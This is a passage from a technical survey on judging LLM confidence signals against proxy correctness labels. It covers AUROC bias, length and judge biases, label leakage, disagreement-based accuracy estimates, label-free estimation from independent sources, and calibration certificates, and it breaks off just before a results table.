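With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes a measured one of 0.71. Independent errors can only move the measured AUROC toward chance, unless $a + b$ exceeds 1, in which case the proxy is worse than chance and the order reverses.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove this in an appendix to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, leaving the result as a sum of the four cases. In the main text they call AUROC "unbiased" when errors are independent, but in the appendix they correctly describe it as biased toward 0.5. Only the comparison between signals is safe, because the same factor shrinks every signal's distance from 0.5 and the better signal still scores higher on average.

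The shrinkage is worst for agents that rarely fail. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and a judge model correctly labels 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. Of every 100 tasks, the judge labels 18 as failures, of which nine are real and nine are false alarms. So $b$ is 0.5, $a$ is about 0.01, and a true AUROC of 0.80 shrinks to 0.65. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula, in which random label flips with probability $p$ multiply the AUROC's distance from ½ by $1-2p$. That would predict 0.74 here, but their derivation assumes equal numbers of successes and failures. Santilli and colleagues call $1-a$ the "true positive rate", but most fields call it precision and use "true positive rate" for the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes.

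When the proxy's errors depend on the signal, the measured AUROC can be higher or lower than the true one. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and half of each kind are correct. A confidence signal based only on length then has a true AUROC of 0.5. Suppose also that the proxy accepts 95% of correct short answers but only 65% of correct long ones, and wrongly accepts 25% of incorrect short answers but only 5% of incorrect long ones. The proxy judges 82.5% of the answers correctly, yet the measured AUROC is 0.63 if the signal favours short answers and 0.37 if it favours long ones.

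### Text overlap and answer length

The short-answer example resembles many real studies, which judge whether an answer is correct by how much text it shares with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Its F1 version is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words in that sequence and the share of the reference's words in it. For the question about the Suez Canal, with "1869" as the reference, "in 1869" scores 0.67 and "The canal opened in 1869" scores 0.33. At the common cut-off of 0.5, the longer answer counts as wrong.

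Total token probability also penalises long answers, so a longer correct answer tends to get both lower confidence and a failure label. This match improves the signal's measured performance.

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight uncertainty methods, seven ways of deciding correctness, four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models answered every question in one brief sentence. The ranking of the methods changed when only the way of deciding correctness changed. Answer length, used alone as an uncertainty score, competed well with the other methods when the correctness labels came from word overlap or from the similarity of text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but it ranked last when the labels came from judge models.

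Human annotators judged 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, with four annotators per answer, to test which labels to believe. The labels that matched theirs best came from a prompted Qwen2.5-72B and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. The ROUGE-L version that counts only the reference's words came next. It doesn't penalise long answers, but a model could exploit it by listing several wrong answers beside the right one. Most of the other overlap and embedding measures matched the annotators poorly, partly because the best cut-off varied between datasets.

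Researchers who can choose the correctness measure can easily make a favoured signal look better. When Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the most favourable measure for each method, perplexity, the reciprocal of the geometric-mean token probability, ranked in the top three in 44% of their comparisons, up from 12.5%. Some measures also fail for simple reasons. A widely used implementation of BLEU, another overlap score, returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than four words, and most references in these datasets have one or two.

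Some effects of length are real, though. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the average over several judges as their reference, and answer length alone still made the top three in 31% of comparisons. Their judges may have had a length bias too, or models may ramble when they don't know the answer. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer answers were less accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but that quality scores in machine translation hardly changed with length.

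Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then subtract the prediction. This needs no labels on translation tasks. On mathematics and summarisation, they also add back the part of the length trend that reflects quality, which takes quality labels to estimate. They also found that dividing by length doesn't solve the problem. Perplexity and mean token entropy both average over tokens, and on the tasks they plotted, both fell as answers grew longer, so the bias had reversed direction. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a length-normalised signal is safe to test against a length-biased proxy.

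Length is the easiest shared factor to measure, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words may be another, since they could raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce overlap with the reference. A predictor trained on the proxy's labels can share errors with the proxy even more directly. It may have learned the proxy's mistakes, and it would then score higher for reproducing them when tested against the same proxy.

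### Judge models as the proxy

Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models wherever possible, after checking them against human annotators on the task at hand. This seems right for question-answering benchmarks, but their judges could see a reference answer and only had to decide whether two short texts meant the same thing. The airline has no reference answers. Its judge would have to work out from the log whether the agent did what the customer needed, which is much harder. (The judges that Advani tested on tau2-bench did poorly at a similar task.)

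The same paper warns against using one model both to produce the confidence signal and to judge the answers. If a model has wrongly learned that the canal opened in 1859, it may give that answer with high confidence and then approve it as a judge. The paper suggests that judge errors are rare enough to limit the damage. This is plausible when the judge is given the correct answer, but much less so when it must rely on its own knowledge.

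Using a different model removes the most obvious overlap, but judges also vary a lot. The verdict on the same answer can change with the prompt, or even between two runs of the same prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUROC separately for each of several judges and prompts, then averaging. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was up to 0.04, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.08, roughly as large as the differences between many methods. Using four judges halved that margin, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judge calls in the study cost about $40.

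Averaging across judges reduces the error that differs between them, but it doesn't remove an error they all make or undo the shrinkage toward 0.5. Ielanskyi and colleagues found what looks like a shared error on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with strict constraints that a program can check exactly. A correct text can look nothing like the reference. Most of the judges failed to reproduce the checker's ranking of the methods, and only the largest models with a specially adapted prompt came close.

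Reference answers can be wrong too. The researchers read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One asked what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the reference answer was "(Wild) at", presumably missing a "c". Another asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

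### When the proxy reads the same text

Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, studied a form of circularity that is easy to create by accident, in which the signal and the proxy are computed from the same few words. Their signal was meant to detect when two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B-it, disagree about whether to refuse a request. It measured the difference in wording between the first 50 characters of the two responses, and the proxy checked the same 50 characters for refusal phrases. On XSTest, a set of prompts for testing whether models refuse too much, the signal's AUROC was 0.985 against this proxy but 0.592 against a judge's verdict on the complete responses.

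One of the prompts asked for the best way to steal a car. Both models refused, but Gemma's response opened with a refusal to provide instructions, while Qwen's opened by introducing a thinking process and refused only later. The signal reported a disagreement because the openings were very different, and the proxy reported one because only Gemma's opening contained a refusal phrase. Of the 13 pairs that the proxy flagged as disagreements, 11 followed this pattern.

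This example's result depends on debatable refusal labels, so Weon and Kang rely instead on a more controlled experiment with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The proxy was whether the correct answer's text appeared in the response, and the target was correctness. They varied only the amount of text that the signal and the proxy both used. At 50 characters, the signal's AUROC was about 0.70 against the proxy and 0.51 against correctness. At 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. An evaluator with only the proxy would have preferred the 50-character version because it had the highest AUROC against the proxy.

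Their test for this problem keeps the signal fixed and applies the same proxy rule only to text that was not used to compute the signal. If the association disappears, shared text is a likely explanation. On HotpotQA, the association fell only to 0.63, because the opening words also predicted whether the answer text would appear later, even though they didn't predict correctness. Applying the proxy to the whole response can't replace this test, because the whole response still includes the shared words.

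The test was inconclusive in 13 of 20 cases, mostly because there were too few positive labels, too little remaining text or too many tied scores. The cases show that a poor signal can still reach an AUROC of 0.985 against a proxy. All 20 came from the same pair of small models, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Labels inherited from how an item was made

A label can also leak through the construction of the test set. Suppose an evaluator labels all expert-written answers as successes and all of a weak model's answers as failures, without checking any of them. A signal that responds only to writing style could separate the two groups almost perfectly. Even if the labels are correct, that separation wouldn't show that the signal detects errors.

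*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this leak by training simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On a dataset whose labels came from how its items were generated, the predictors picked the preferred answer in 99.6% of pairs. On four public sets used to evaluate judges and reward models, they were right on 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The designers of one of these sets, RewardBench, had tried to remove length bias by making preferred answers no longer than rejected ones. As a result, always picking the shorter answer was right in 59.7% of pairs.

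The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. The labels may be poor, or people may really prefer answers with certain surface features, and the study provides no way to distinguish these explanations. In either case, high agreement with such a set is weaker evidence than it seems that a judge can recognise correct answers.

The study also tested seven judges on small edits to scientific claims. Three people had confirmed which edits changed how far a claim went beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. All seven were small, inexpensive models, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56%, so stronger judges may do better. Still, an evaluator who checks only whether repeated verdicts match could consider a judge reliable even though it misses most real differences.

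### Benchmarks with exact answers

Some benchmarks avoid proxy labels by using tasks whose correct answers are known exactly. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes multiple-choice questions and treats each option as if the model had written it in reply to an open question. The confidence method scores every option, and the evaluator checks whether the correct ones score higher. This removes the step of matching the model's answer to a reference answer, which can matter a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, changing the cut-off for text similarity was enough to move the same confidence measure from the top of the ranking to the bottom. But the model didn't write the options, so a method might rank them well and still miss mistakes in the model's own answers.

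*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tests models' own output on SALT, a benchmark that generates six kinds of task. Each task has a single correct long answer, so a program can check every part without a judge. Across more than 50 models, confidence ranked whole lines reasonably well but largely failed to identify which item in a line was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more accurate but the confidence ranking worse.

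Results from these benchmarks are trustworthy for the benchmarks' own tasks. They can show that a signal ranks errors poorly even under ideal conditions, or that one method is better than another when no biased proxy affects the comparison. But SALT's tasks are artificial, and a signal that works on them might not work on refund requests.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

A subtler form of circularity appears in research that estimates a model's error rate from disagreement alone. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, changing only random details such as the starting weights or the order of the images. They measured how often the two networks disagreed on unlabelled test images. If each network has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from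 0 to $2\varepsilon$. On three standard image datasets it was close to $\varepsilon$, usually a little below.

This looks like a way to measure accuracy without labels, and the paper explains it with a theorem. If the whole collection of networks that the training procedure could produce is well calibrated on the test data, the expected disagreement rate equals the expected error rate. Calibrated here means that when a share $q$ of the networks choose a class, that class is correct a share $q$ of the time. The authors say they don't prove why this calibration should hold in practice.

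Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the approach is circular, and simplified the mathematics enough to make the problem visible. For an image $x$, let $p_k(x)$ be the share of networks that choose class $k$, and $q_k(x)$ the true probability of that class. Averaged over images,

$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_k p_k(x)^2, \qquad \text{error} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_k p_k(x)\,q_k(x).$$

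The expression for disagreement contains no true labels. It gives the error rate the networks would have if their vote shares were the true probabilities. This equals their actual error rate when the vote shares are right on average, which is roughly what calibration means. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that an error estimate computed from the networks' confidence is accurate if that confidence is accurate.

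The same formulas apply to repeated answers from a language model. Suppose the samples for a question split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three answers. Two random samples then disagree with probability 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. If the answer with a share of 0.3 is correct, a random sample is wrong with probability 0.70. Such gaps between disagreement and error cancel over many questions only if the shares are calibrated. In the five-group example, samples in the top group never disagree, but half the answers are wrong.

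Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a certain calibration error. But measuring that calibration error requires labels for the same data, and those labels would already give the error rate. Kirsch and Gal found that it is unsafe to measure calibration on old labelled data instead and assume that it carries over, because calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on data like the training set. An operator would most want a reliable estimate when the networks disagree often.

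The empirical finding is still interesting. Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on images in a different style from their training data, such as cartoons after training on photographs. With pre-trained networks, the equality roughly held for all but three combinations of training and test style. Someone with similar classifiers and similar data could reasonably use disagreement as a rough warning of falling accuracy. It wouldn't validate a confidence signal, though, because an overall error rate doesn't show which tasks failed. (Estimating accuracy from several sources whose errors are independent is a different method with different assumptions.)

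### Testing for circularity

An easy first step is to list everything that went into the signal and the proxy: the text each one uses, the models involved, any reference answers, and any labels used in training. Suppose the airline's agent states its confidence at the end of each conversation, and a judge reads the whole conversation, including the agent's closing message. If that message falsely claims that the refund went through, both the confidence and the verdict could be too favourable. A proxy based on the refund records would not have this problem.

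Next, the evaluator can change where the proxy gets its information. They can hide the closing message from the judge, use a judge from another developer, or replace the judge with a database query for the tasks where one exists. They can also test a dummy signal such as message length. If the dummy scores nearly as well as the real signal under one proxy and near chance under another, the two proxies probably differ in how much length affects their errors.

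A drop in AUROC after such a change is ambiguous, because a less accurate proxy lowers the AUROC even when its errors are independent. Comparing two signals can help resolve this. If the proxy's errors are independent of both signals, they shrink both AUROCs' distances from 0.5 by the same factor, which leaves the ratio of the distances unchanged. For example, if agreement and stated confidence score 0.80 and 0.70 under one judge, their distances from 0.5 are 0.30 and 0.20, a ratio of 3 to 2. Scores of 0.68 and 0.62 under another judge give the same ratio, which is consistent with ordinary noise. If the second judge instead gives 0.62 and 0.66, then unless the sample is very small, at least one judge must share errors with at least one signal. An unchanged ratio is less informative, because both judges may share the same errors.

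A few true labels give a more direct test. On the labelled tasks, the evaluator can compute the AUROC once against the proxy labels and once against the true labels. They can also check whether the proxy passes more of the tasks that really failed when confidence is high. Suppose 40 of 200 labelled tasks failed, and the proxy passed 12 of the 20 failures with higher confidence but only 4 of the 20 with lower confidence. If the proxy's errors were independent of the signal, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The proxy would then be making the signal look better than it is, and collecting more proxy labels would not fix that.

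## What can be established when no outcome is known?

We cannot tell from confidence scores alone whether a signal works, because the same scores are compatible with opposite outcomes. If every success had been a failure and every failure a success, the airline's log would be the same, but the signal's AUROC would be $1-A$ instead of $A$.

Calibration can't be established without outcomes either. Any set of confidence scores is consistent with perfect calibration, because each task's chance of success could equal its confidence. Any other curve from confidence to success rate fits the same log just as well.

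Methods that work without known outcomes each rely on their own assumptions. Some assess ranking, some assess calibration, and some estimate only average accuracy.

### Labels from an earlier period

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing everything about the old labelled data and exactly which inputs now occur is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs. One must also assume enough about what changed to fix the probability of each label for every input. No single method therefore works for every kind of change.

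Suppose the airline labelled all its tasks last spring, and that confidence takes only two values, high and low:

| | High confidence | Low confidence | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks, spring | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Success rate, spring | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of tasks, this month | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Success rate this month if each score means what it did | 90% | 50% | 62% |
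| Success rate this month if successes and failures get the same scores as before | 60% | 14% | 28% |

In the fourth row, only the mix of tasks has changed. In the fifth, failures have become more common but look the same as before, perhaps because the refund system has started to reject valid requests. Both rows fit the spring labels and this month's scores exactly. The AUROC, which was 0.74 in spring, is now 0.68 in the fourth row and still 0.74 in the fifth.

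Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate of average accuracy, called Average Thresholded Confidence. They choose a threshold so that the share of old tasks scoring above it equals the old success rate. The estimate is the share of new tasks scoring above the same threshold. For example, if 70% of the spring tasks succeeded and 70% scored above 0.8, the threshold is 0.8. If 60% of this month's tasks score above it, the estimated accuracy is 60%. On their image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They note that their theorem implies the method must still fail for some changes.

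### What repeated answers prove

When each question has exactly one right answer, the agreement among repeated answers to a question limits the share of them that can be right. Let $C$ be the agreement, meaning the share of samples that give the most common answer. If that answer is right, the share of samples that are right is $C$. If it is wrong, the right answer's share is at most $C$, because no other answer is more common, and at most $1-C$, because only that share of samples gave a different answer.

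| Agreement | Accuracy over samples if the most common answer is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | at most 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | at most 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | at most 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The fraction of samples that are correct can't exceed the agreement $C$, so accuracy must be low when agreement is low. High agreement leaves accuracy unknown, because ten identical answers could be all right or all wrong. The bound also holds for averages, so if mean agreement over a set of questions is 0.62, at most 62% of the samples are correct.

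This bound limits the accuracy of individual samples, not of the majority vote. With agreement of 0.3 on every question, the most common answer could still be right every time. The bound also doesn't show that answers with higher agreement are more likely to be right. A model could be right whenever agreement is 0.5 and wrong whenever it is 1.0 without breaking the bound.

The bound also depends on grouping the answers correctly. In the Suez Canal example, comparing raw strings gave an agreement of 0.3, although six of the ten samples gave the right year. Applying the bound to that figure would wrongly imply that at most 30% were right. The bound also fails for questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a Mediterranean port, because correct answers can again fall into different groups.

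### Three sources with independent errors

A more ambitious method estimates how accurate several sources are from how often they match. Suppose the airline has three rough indicators of success, each giving +1 for success and −1 for failure:

- the confidence signal, cut at a threshold
- a judge model that reads the conversation
- whether the customer contacts the airline again within a week (+1 if not)

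The method measures each source's balanced accuracy $\pi$, which is the average of the share of real successes it marks +1 and the share of real failures it marks −1. Random guessing gives 0.5. For a signal with only two levels, balanced accuracy equals AUROC, so $\pi$ also measures how well the source ranks successes above failures.

The key assumption is that the sources are conditionally independent. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, show that the covariance between the verdicts $f_i$ and $f_j$ of any two sources is then

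$$\operatorname{Cov}(f_i, f_j) = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1),$$

where $b$ is the share of tasks that succeeded minus the share that failed. Once the outcome is fixed, the two verdicts vary independently, so they move together only because both respond to the outcome. The more accurate the sources, the larger the covariance.

Suppose half the tasks succeeded, so $b = 0$. The log gives a covariance of 0.24 between confidence and the judge, 0.30 between confidence and repeat contact, and 0.20 between the judge and repeat contact. Write $v = 2\pi - 1$ for each source. Multiplying the two covariances that involve confidence and dividing by the third leaves

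$$v_{\text{conf}}^2 = \frac{0.24 \times 0.30}{0.20} = 0.36,$$

so $v_{\text{conf}} = 0.6$ and the balanced accuracy of confidence is 0.80. Then $v$ is 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 for the judge and 0.30/0.6 = 0.5 for repeat contact, which gives balanced accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75. Nobody has looked up a single outcome.

Now suppose that the confidence signal and the judge both trust the agent's closing message, so they make some of the same mistakes when it falsely claims a refund. Their true accuracies stay the same, but their covariance rises from 0.24 to 0.44. This doesn't take many shared mistakes. If errors are equally common on successes and failures, both sources are now wrong on 11% of tasks instead of 6%. The same calculation then gives very different results:

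| Source | True balanced accuracy | Estimate with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Judge | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Repeat contact | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The two sources that err together now look better than the one with independent errors. Three unknowns can always fit three covariances whose product is positive, as long as no estimate exceeds 1, so the airline can't detect the mistake from the data.

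A fourth source allows a partial check of the independence assumption. There are then six covariances for four unknowns, and independence requires $q_{12}q_{34} = q_{13}q_{24} = q_{14}q_{23}$, where $q_{ij}$ is the covariance of sources $i$ and $j$. These equalities fail if two sources share an error. But they can hold exactly when all four sources respond to something other than success. If the sources all respond to whether the conversation ended politely, for example, the method estimates how accurately each one detects politeness.

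Parisi and colleagues analyse a related case, in which a "cartel" of sources follows its own target instead of the truth. The covariances between cartel members depend on how closely they follow that target. The paper's weighted vote can withstand a small cartel, but language models trained on similar text could easily make up most of the sources.

The method also needs an assumption about sign. Balanced accuracies of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25 would produce the same covariances as 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75, because swapping all successes and failures leaves the log unchanged. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the sources, or at least two of three, are better than random. The division above also fails if a source is exactly at chance, because its covariances are zero.

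Unequal numbers of successes and failures shrink the covariances. If 90% of tasks succeed, $1-b^2$ is 0.36, and someone who wrongly assumed equal numbers would estimate the confidence signal's balanced accuracy at 0.68 instead of 0.80. The sources would still be ranked correctly, which is all Parisi and colleagues aimed for. Jaffe and colleagues also recovered each source's accuracy on successes and failures separately. They estimated $b$ from how three sources vary together, which requires independence among triples as well as pairs.

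Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 1,000 tasks and balanced verdicts, each covariance has a standard error of about 0.03. A larger log reduces this error but not the distortion from a shared error. Jaffe and colleagues report that their combined classifier did well on real data where independence held only roughly, but a combined classifier can do well even when the accuracy estimates behind it are inaccurate.

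### The same method for ranked scores

*Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky, 2018) presents SUMMA, a method that infers the AUROC of conditionally independent signals from the covariance of their ranks. Using ranks avoids cutting confidence at a threshold, which discards most of the ranking.

Spearman's coefficient makes the idea easy to state. When two signals are conditionally independent, their ranks move together only through success, and the algebra reduces to a product:

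$$\rho_{ij} = \rho_i\,\rho_j.$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the rank correlation between signals $i$ and $j$, computable from the log, and $\rho_i$ is signal $i$'s rank correlation with task success. If three signals have $\rho_{12} = 0.24$, $\rho_{13} = 0.30$ and $\rho_{23} = 0.20$, their rank correlations with success would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Converting these to AUROC requires the success rate $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the three correlations become AUROCs of 0.85, 0.73 and 0.79.

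The same product gives a quick test that can rule out conditional independence but can't confirm it. A signal's rank correlation with success can't exceed $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, so two conditionally independent signals can't have a rank correlation above $3p(1-p)$ with each other. That limit is 0.75 when half the tasks succeed but only 0.27 when 90% do. If the airline's agent succeeds about 90% of the time and two of its signals correlate at 0.5, they can't be conditionally independent.

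Many confidence signals give thousands of tasks the same value, so ties need some care. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which applies SUMMA to particle collisions, breaks ties at random. Breaking ties at random gives, on average, the same AUROC as counting each tied pair as half correct.

When sources are not independent, the SUMMA paper suggests grouping similar ones into blocks and averaging the predictions within each block first. An operator would probably have to put one model's stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement in a single block, and would then need to find two more independent sources.

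### A second model as a source

Another language model is the easiest source to add. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran the first model's answer through a second model, the verifier, which generated no text. Cross-model perplexity is the answer's perplexity computed from the verifier's token probabilities instead of the first model's. It is high when the verifier gives the answer's tokens low probabilities. In one example, Llama-3-8B was asked when the United States entered the Second World War and answered 1942 with high confidence, but Qwen2.5-7B gave that token a low probability. A second measure, cross-model entropy, is how spread out the verifier's probabilities are at each position, regardless of which token the first model wrote there.

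On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Cross-model perplexity did better in 12 of 15 model pairs. Its advantage was much smaller on GSM8K (0.62 compared with 0.58), and on TriviaQA without supporting text, the model's own entropy did better (0.78 compared with 0.75).

Gorbett and Jana also tested costlier methods on the pairs whose verifier was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first model. The mean AUROCs were:

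| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Verifier answers too, and a program compares | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Having the verifier answer the question itself works better on every benchmark than either of the two measures that need less compute. On GSM8K, this may be partly because one of the verifiers, Qwen2.5-7B, is right 90% of the time, so its answers are close to ground-truth labels.

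All these results concern ranking. The signals can be computed without labels, but checking whether they worked required labels, and the results varied a lot. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. The two models were about equally accurate on that dataset, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge. An operator without labels couldn't tell whether a signal was working or failing in this way.

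### Errors that two models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often such errors coincide. They had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims from five datasets. Their main measure is false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then false agreement is

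$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The rate at which two models both accept a false claim is the sum of the rate expected if their errors were independent and an excess due to correlation. The study measured this rate for the models' own yes-or-no answers and for probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations. When the two methods accepted equal numbers of claims, the answers of two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims, and independent errors would account for 9.3 points of that. With one kind of probe, the total was 9.1%, of which independent errors would account for 5.4 points. The probes made fewer errors than the models' answers, but those errors were no more independent.

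Conditional independence clearly fails in these data. Depending on the probe, errors were positively correlated in 89% or 100% of the 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

The study also tested the Dawid–Skene estimator, a 1979 method that relies on the same independence assumption as the three-source calculation. It should give an upper limit on false agreement without labels. For the models' answers about film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded the estimated limit in 51 of 78 model pairs. The estimator had counted agreement on false claims as evidence that the claims were true.

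Some shared errors can be detected without labels and without assuming that models err independently. The study paired each claim with its complement, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, and two models that both do so must share that error. The check misses a shared error when both models accept only the false claim, because their verdicts look the same as agreement on the true one.

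How much false agreement the check catches depends on how the models answer. It initially caught 71% to 98%, largely because the models said yes too readily and therefore often accepted both claims. After adjustment for this bias, it caught 78% for short factual statements and between 30% and 45% on three datasets with longer claims. For one type of probe, the share fell to 5% on one dataset. The check catches the least false agreement in consistent models, which are the ones an operator would most like to use.

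No other analysis of the same verdicts could find the remaining shared errors. If the labels for which claim in a pair is true are swapped, agreement on the truth becomes a shared error, but the verdicts stay the same. The study proves that the share the check detects is the best possible lower bound on shared errors without further assumptions, and that the only upper bound is the rate at which both models accept the same claim.

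Choosing a verifier from a different model family barely helped. With one type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. By the formula, they would both accept 4% of false claims even if their errors were independent, and choosing a model from another family would not change that part. With an error correlation of 0.36, as within a family, the total is 9.8%. With 0.26, as across families, it is 8.2%, but it rises to 9.0% if the model from the other family is slightly less accurate and accepts 23% of false claims. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so it seems better to measure a particular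 pair's shared errors than to rely on the models' coming from different families.

This weakens Gorbett and Jana's conclusion that diversity was enough. They based it on finding that, on MMLU, verifiers of the same size from other families worked as well as much stronger ones, but they had no same-size pairs from one family for comparison. The later study makes that comparison, though it has models judge fixed claims rather than each other's answers.

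Confidence can still help find false claims among those that both models accept. The study ranked these claims by their distance from the less certain probe's decision boundary, which requires no labels beyond those used to fit the probes. The AUROC for finding false claims was 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. In one test, a review found errors in 23% of the least certain tenth of these claims, compared with 10% of a random selection.

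### Checks from logical coherence

Complementary questions can also reveal poor calibration. Suppose a model is asked separately whether a refund was issued and whether it was not, and its average probability is 0.8 for each. The true frequencies must add up to 1, but these averages add up to 1.6. However many refunds were issued, the two averages are therefore off by at least 0.6 in total, so the calibration error averaged over the two questions is at least 0.3.

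*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) extends this argument to larger sets of logically related questions. It produces a certificate, which is a lower bound on calibration error that holds with a stated statistical confidence. A positive certificate is evidence of miscalibration, but a certificate of zero doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, because a model can be perfectly coherent and badly wrong. For example, it could always assign 0.9 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation when each is true half the time.

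A single question can never produce a positive certificate unless its answer is logically certain, by the same weighted-coin argument that applies to any list of scores. With several questions, a positive certificate still doesn't show which answers are wrong. In the refund example, either answer of 0.8 could be exactly right, with all the error in the other.

Incoherence on individual tasks is also easy to misread, because a model can be incoherent on every task and still be calibrated. Suppose a refund was issued in half of the tasks. A model asked whether the refund was issued answers 0 or 1 and is always right, but when asked whether it was not issued, the model always answers 0.5. Its two answers add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, yet both are calibrated. Marginal calibration error compares the probabilities a model states for each question with how often the answer is yes when it states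 them. In another of Kato's examples, an auditor who reported the average incoherence as marginal calibration error would claim three times as much error as the data can prove.

Kato tested four predictors on two text-classification datasets and preregistered the analysis. One of the eight predictor-dataset combinations failed the pilot's entry criterion. The other seven gave positive certificates, ranging from 0.029 for the commercial decision model Jev to 0.194 for the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. Each turned positive after 170 to 1,580 items. The certificates were between about half and nine tenths of the calibration error estimated with labels.

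These certificates don't measure how well a signal ranks tasks. If a model's answers to both questions are 0.15 too high on every task, the certificate will be positive, but the answers to either question may still rank the tasks perfectly. The airline could use the check to reject a claim that "0.9 means 90%", but not to decide whether the signal picks out the right tasks for review.

### Recalibration against a trusted model

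Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, try to correct a model's calibration without labels. They assume access to a weaker reference model that is already calibrated. In their example, the stronger model gives a probability of 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, which averages 40%. The reference model always gives 50%. If the reference is calibrated, the true frequency is 50%, so the stronger model's probabilities must be too low on average.

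The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. When change is measured by squared distance, the method raises the probabilities to 20% and 80%. This lowers the mean squared error by 0.01 for any outcomes under which the reference is calibrated. More generally, Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when no set of outcomes could make both models calibrated.

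In the experiments, the stronger models were three chat-tuned models with about 8 billion parameters. The references were their base versions, the same models before chat training, which are usually less accurate but better calibrated. The comparison method, supervised temperature scaling, uses labelled questions to fit a single number that makes all the model's probabilities more or less extreme. The table shows calibration error:

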